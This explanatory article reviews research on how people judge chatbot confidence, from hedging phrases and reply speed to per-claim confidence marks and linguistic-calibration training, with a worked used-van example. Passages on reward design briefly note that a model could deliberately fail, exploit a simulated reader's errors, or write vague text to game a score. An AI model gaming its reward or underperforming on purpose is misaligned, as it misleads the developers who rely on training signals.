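A calibrated percentage helps only if the reader interprets it correctly. Most chatbot answers give no percentage, so people judge them by tone and length, and sometimes by how quickly they appear. Long answers are harder to judge, because one paragraph may mix claims that deserve very different amounts of trust.

### How well do readers judge an ordinary answer?

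Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much readers can tell from a model's explanation. In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions, along with a model's answer and explanation for each one, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers calculated the models' internal confidence from token probabilities but did not show it to the readers.

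| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the readers did little better than chance. On the exam questions, the readers also greatly overestimated how likely the answers were to be correct. People who thought they knew a subject were no better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5's answers, those who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29, the same as everyone else.

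These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. That expectation can't explain the readers' low AUROC, which depends only on the order of their estimates.

#### Longer explanations

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words.

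Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare statement. But the added length didn't help them find errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and there was moderate evidence of no real difference. Showing more reasoning can therefore backfire by making wrong answers more convincing too.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two untested guesses about why a model's explanations convey more confidence than its token probabilities do. One is preference training, since people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has written its answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

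#### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The second experiment also varied how sure the model sounded. Some explanations began with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates rose strongly with each increase in stated confidence.

The researchers then simulated a model whose wording reflects its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a question where confidence was low. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved in this subset. The thresholds for low and high confidence came from the same data, which could exaggerate the improvement, though other thresholds gave similar results.

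Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved readers' judgement of its answers but did not make their own answers more accurate, because readers who recognised a doubtful answer had no better one to give. On the exam questions, readers also had to choose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A useful mark of confidence should therefore also give the alternatives or show the reader where to look.

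### How readers interpret hedges and percentages

Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues measured how often people rely on an answer when a particular phrase introduces it. They used a simulated trivia task with phrases taken from chatbots. These are some of the results in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024):

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
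| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure in the table is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Readers treated "I'm not sure" almost as a refusal to answer, yet it was the chat models' most common hedge. They produced it 2,338 times, compared with 748 for the next most common, "I'm not entirely sure".

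If a model adds "I'm not sure" to an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, most people will ignore the answer. That may be sensible if they can easily look up the correct one, but if they can't, they lose a useful guess.

Kim and colleagues (2024) studied models that began answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the phrases changed how much people trusted and relied on the answers, but the effect depended heavily on the exact wording.

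Percentages remove the vagueness of "fairly sure", but readers may still disagree about what the percentage measures. In interviews, Warren and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, showed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 a mock conversation about a medicine's side effects, with a confidence label under each reply. Some thought a percentage meant the probability that the reply was correct. Others thought it meant the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview.

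A single confidence label on a long answer could apply to the whole answer or to each claim, and the two readings lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a chatbot gives an answer containing ten independent, equally likely claims and labels it "70% confident". If that means a 70% chance that the whole answer is right, each claim has about a 96% chance of being true (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.7). If it means that each claim has a 70% chance, all ten will be true only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03).

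### Speed and the expectation that machines are sure

People also infer confidence from things other than wording. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident each seemed. The same formulas generated both agents' choices and response times, but participants rated the robot as more confident.

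The effect persisted when Colombatto and Fleming called the machine a "computer algorithm" and when the task was a general knowledge quiz, but it was weaker when the task was to identify emotions. In the final experiment, they changed what participants believed about the agents' ability and found that these beliefs helped produce the effect. People who expect machines to be accurate will probably read an unhedged sentence from a chatbot as more confident than the same sentence from a person.

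Participants also interpreted quick decisions as a sign of confidence, HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports. Slow replies can also impress people. Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov of New York University had 240 people do office-style tasks with a chatbot that replied after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The model was the same in all three conditions, but people who waited longer thought its replies were more carefully considered, according to ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You* (2026). NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* adds that brief delays made the replies seem more useful.

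These findings are compatible, since someone can seem both hesitant and thoughtful. In the chatbot experiment, the delay was artificial and unrelated to whether the reply was right. Readers could give the same undeserved credit to a reasoning model that takes 20 seconds to reply, unless its text shows which claims are doubtful.

### How to mark claims one at a time

When a paragraph contains both nearly certain claims and guesses, a developer can mark the confidence of each claim separately, in three steps.

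1. Split the text into claims that someone could check. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, used a language model to do this for biographies. One biography stated that the racing car designer Rory Byrne was born in 1949 and began his career in the 1970s, which are two claims. The same biography called him "renowned", which is too subjective to check, so a scorer would leave it out.
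2. Estimate the confidence of each claim. The developer can ask the model for a percentage, or sample several paragraphs and count how many make the same claim.
3. Show the result to the reader, by adding a number, highlighting the doubtful words or rewriting the sentence.

The second step can mislead when claims depend on each other. A biography might say that Byrne joined a team in 1981 and helped it win championships. The second claim can hardly be true if he never worked there, so a reader who treats the two percentages as independent will misjudge the chance that both are true.

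For the third step, studies of highlighting give mixed results. In one study described by Warren and colleagues, highlighting text according to how factual it was made answers easier to check and increased trust. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. Readers seem to treat a highlight partly as a warning not to rely on the text, much as they treat "I'm not sure".

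To check whether the finished text communicates the intended confidence, a developer has to convert its hedges back into numbers. Tao and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 would take about 11 minutes to do this for the answers to one test, while their small model, trained on human ratings, takes just over a second, which is fast enough for developers to use it during training.

### Calibrating what the reader believes

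Band and colleagues define the calibration of a long text by the beliefs readers form from it. Suppose a doctor asks a model to write up a patient's case, then uses the text to diagnose the patient. The doctor might put condition A at 60% and condition B at 40%. The model is linguistically calibrated for this doctor if diagnoses the doctor puts at 60% turn out to be right about 60% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

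Let *z* be the text, *x* the later question and *y* its true answer. The reader's forecast *f*(*x*, *z*) gives a probability to each possible answer. In a weaker version of the definition, only the reader's favourite answer has to be calibrated, so for every level of confidence *β*:

Pr(favourite answer is right | reader gives it probability *β*) = *β*

The stronger version requires the whole forecast to match how often each answer turns out to be true. Both versions depend on how the reader interprets the text. If one doctor reads "fairly sure" as 60% and another reads it as 85%, the same text can be calibrated for the first and misleading for the second.

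This definition connects calibration to decisions. Suppose drug 1 cures every patient with condition A and none with B, while drug 2 cures 80% of patients with either condition. A doctor who reads a confident diagnosis of A will choose drug 1. But if the true probability of A is 60%, drug 1 will work only 60% of the time. A text that conveyed this probability would lead the doctor to choose drug 2.

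#### The training loop

Band and colleagues applied the definition to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They began by teaching it to write about its own uncertainty:

1. Turn a trivia question into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. Sample many paragraphs from the model.
3. Have a stronger model summarise them in one paragraph, with confidence statements that reflect how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples name one band and 5% another, the summary gives the first band high confidence and mentions the second as a possibility.
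4. Train the small model to write such summaries directly, from a single attempt.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to answer the original trivia question. This reader consisted of two small networks, one that listed the possible answers mentioned in the paragraph and one that gave each a probability. The reward was:

ln *f*(*y*) − *λ* |1 − Σ *f*(*y*′)|

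The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. The second is a penalty, with weight *λ*, that applies when the reader's probabilities don't add up to 1. Another penalty kept the model from changing too much from its starting version, so that it would be less likely to exploit the simulated reader's mistakes.

In one example, the model had to describe the book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples. It gave *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and other books 5%. If a reader adopted these figures, the model would score ln 0.75, or −0.29, because *Treasure Island* is correct. If the model had given that book only 15%, it would have scored −1.90.

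Rewarding a model according to the probability the reader gives to the true answer removes the incentive to fail on purpose, because a deliberately wrong or empty paragraph would score very badly. That incentive can arise when the reward is correctness plus the logarithmic score.

#### Results

Band and colleagues compared this model with another copy of Llama 2 7B that they had trained only to be factual. They told readers to ignore their prior knowledge and rely on the text. A language model simulated the readers in every row except the first.

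| Test | Accuracy, trained to be factual | Reader ECE | Accuracy, linguistic calibration | Reader ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 0.40 | 60.1% | 0.12 |
| Science exam questions | 56.1% | 0.44 | 56.9% | 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0% | 0.62 | 38.9% | 0.34 |
| Claims in 500 biographies | 39.9% | 0.60 | 46.8% | 0.27 |

In every row, the factual model's ECE equals its share of wrong answers, as one would expect if readers believed almost everything it wrote. This makes the model easy to beat, because readers who gave every trivia answer a 60% chance of being right would have had an ECE close to zero.

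The reliability diagrams are better evidence. They show that after the model was trained for linguistic calibration, readers' confidence varied widely from question to question and stayed close to the share of right answers at each confidence level. Most of the gain for human readers came from the first stage of training, which cut expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.16. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.12.

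The model was trained on trivia, and its calibration transferred only partly to new subjects. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on biomedical questions was 0.34, which is still far too high for the doctor in the example.

Showing a model examples improved simulated readers' calibration more than asking it for probabilities. When Band and colleagues asked the 2023 version of GPT-4 to state its uncertainty as probabilities, the readers' expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia barely changed, from 0.22 to 0.21. Giving it eight example paragraphs, each a summary of several samples, cut ECE to 0.12. Developers who can't retrain a model could try giving newer models similar examples.

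#### How the score can mislead

The accuracy gain on biographies overstates how much the answers improved. Band and colleagues attribute gains like this one to calibrated models' tendency to make less precise claims. "He worked in motor racing" is more likely to be true than "he joined the team in 1981", but it tells the reader less. A score that counts every true claim equally will favour a model that writes vaguely.

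Their sample biography of Byrne is honest, but it is also tiring to read and doesn't distinguish important doubts from minor ones. Six of its seven sentences contain a confidence statement. The most confident one, "I am certain", introduces the claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1, while the specific claims a reader might want to repeat, such as which teams he designed cars for, have confidence levels of 50% or 75%.

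Tan and colleagues describe a later method, developed by Zhang and colleagues in 2026, that scores every sentence. The model adds a confidence score to each sentence, a judge decides whether the sentence is factually correct, and the model earns a logarithmic score for it. This covers the whole text, while Band and colleagues' training reward covers only one question about each paragraph.

But a sentence-by-sentence reward can also favour uninformative text. A sentence with a 60% chance of being true earns −0.67 on average when the model states 60%, while an obviously true sentence earns 0 when the model states 100%. If the model received no other reward, it would do best by writing only obvious truths. Tan and colleagues note that this method and others like it treat accuracy as secondary, so a developer would also need to reward informative text.

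### One paragraph, marked three ways

Suppose a baker asks an assistant whether a particular used electric van would suit a 150 km daily delivery round. The van and the percentages are invented, and we assume that the percentages are calibrated and the claims are independent.

| Claim | Model's confidence |
|---|---|
| The van went on sale in 2019 | 99% |
| It had a range of 230 km when new | 97% |
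| It has three seats | 95% |
| The battery has lost less than 15% of its capacity | 70% |
| The battery warranty passes to a second owner | 60% |

The recommendation depends on the range, the battery and the warranty. A loss of 15% would still leave about 195 km, but a badly worn battery without a warranty would be an expensive mistake.

The first version hedges everything:

> The van probably went on sale in 2019 and probably had a range of 230 km when new. It probably has three seats. The battery has probably lost less than 15% of its capacity, and the warranty probably passes to you. It should suit your round.

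The second puts a number on every claim:

> The van went on sale in 2019 (99%) and had a range of 230 km when new (97%). It has three seats (95%). The battery has lost less than 15% of its capacity (70%), and the warranty passes to you (60%). It should suit your round.

The third marks only the doubtful claims that could change the decision:

> The van went on sale in 2019, has three seats and had a range of 230 km when new. It suits your round if the battery has lost less than 15% of its capacity and the warranty passes to a second owner. The battery has probably lost less than that (70%), but I'm going by typical wear and know nothing about this one. I think the warranty does pass to a second owner (60%), but that is from memory, so I'd check with the manufacturer before paying.

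The baker may have time to check only one or two claims before buying. The table shows how much each version helps, assuming a reader of the first version picks claims at random.

| | Hedges everywhere | Numbers everywhere | Marks on two claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first claim checked is false | 16% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of likely errors that two checks would find | 40% | 89% | 89% |
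| Chance that the claims behind the recommendation are all true | Can't tell | 41% | 42% |

Like Ben's constant 60%, the uniform hedges don't show which claims are more reliable. A real baker would do better than picking claims to check at random, because it's common sense to check the warranty before the number of seats. But common sense is less help to a reader who doesn't know the subject.

The second version contains all the information, but the baker has to work out which of the five numbers matter and multiply three of them to learn that the recommendation is more likely than not to rest on a false claim. With the third version, the baker can get almost the same probability from two numbers (0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42), and also learns why each claim is doubtful and how to settle one of them.

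Selective marking may lead readers to take every unmarked claim as certain. If a long report has 200 unmarked claims, each 97% likely to be true, about six will be false. To address this, the report can explain near the beginning what it means for a claim to be unmarked, for instance that the author is at least 95% confident in it.

The writer also has to guess what the reader will use the answer for. The number of seats hardly matters to a baker who delivers alone, but it could determine the choice of one who takes two assistants. An interface could show the important marks in the text and keep the remaining percentages behind a button. Warren and colleagues showed their interviewees a design with a similar expandable panel.

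This approach works only if the model assigns lower confidence to claims that are more likely to be wrong. If it assigned 97% confidence to the mistaken warranty claim, the third version would state the error without a caveat, while the first would still give the baker a general warning.

### Do users prefer decisive answers?

A developer might object that marking doubts would drive users to a more decisive competitor, because people like answers that sound sure. The preference for long, detailed explanations gives this some support, since it suggests that people reward what convinces them. The usual reply is that an answer can state most claims decisively and mark only the doubtful ones.

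All eight of Warren and colleagues' interviewees thought it would be useful to know how confident a chatbot was, and some planned to use this to decide how much research to do themselves. They could accept low confidence in a right answer but reacted angrily to the idea of high confidence in a wrong one. One said he would probably stop using AI if that happened. But the reactions of eight young people to pictures of an app are weak evidence of what millions of users will do.

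Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer had either no indicator or one of several kinds, such as confidence labels, percentages or source labels. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, found out whether the answer was right, and rated both again.

The indicators had a small effect on the first ratings and none on the second. The experiment therefore gives developers little reason to fear that confidence marks will put users off, or to expect much benefit from labeling a whole answer. It also doesn't support the interviewees' prediction that people would punish confident errors more than other errors, because the labels made no difference once participants learned that an answer was wrong. A single exchange may be too short to show such an effect, since someone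 who relies on a chatbot every day has more to lose from a confident mistake.

People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator. They may already know to be careful with medical answers, in which case marks would be more useful on subjects where they aren't careful.

Other evidence suggests that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust and satisfaction as well as accuracy. Tao and colleagues cite two experiments for this, one of them by Kim and colleagues.

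However, marking only the doubtful claims doesn't help if readers then dismiss those claims, as most did after "I'm not sure" in the experiments on phrases. "I think the warranty passes to a second owner (60%)" should work better, because it gives readers an answer and a reason to check it. This is a guess based on how people responded to single phrases, and they may respond differently to a phrase in the middle of a long answer.

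In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, most verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting the sources, not by looking at the model's confidence. Sources can persuade people much as length does. In another study by Kim and colleagues, people felt more confident when an answer came with sources, and those who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the answer. But people often don't open links, and they seem to engage more with evidence inside the answer. A mark next to the warranty claim could therefore include the relevant line from the manufacturer's terms, if the assistant has found it.

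Ratings alone can't show whether selective marks are worth having, because readers may like an answer that leads them to a bad decision. A better experiment would give people the same long answer in each of the three versions, let them look up two claims, and then ask them to make a decision with money at stake. Researchers could count how many correct claims readers rejected and how many wrong ones they accepted, and check whether the readers who made the best decisions were also the most satisfied.
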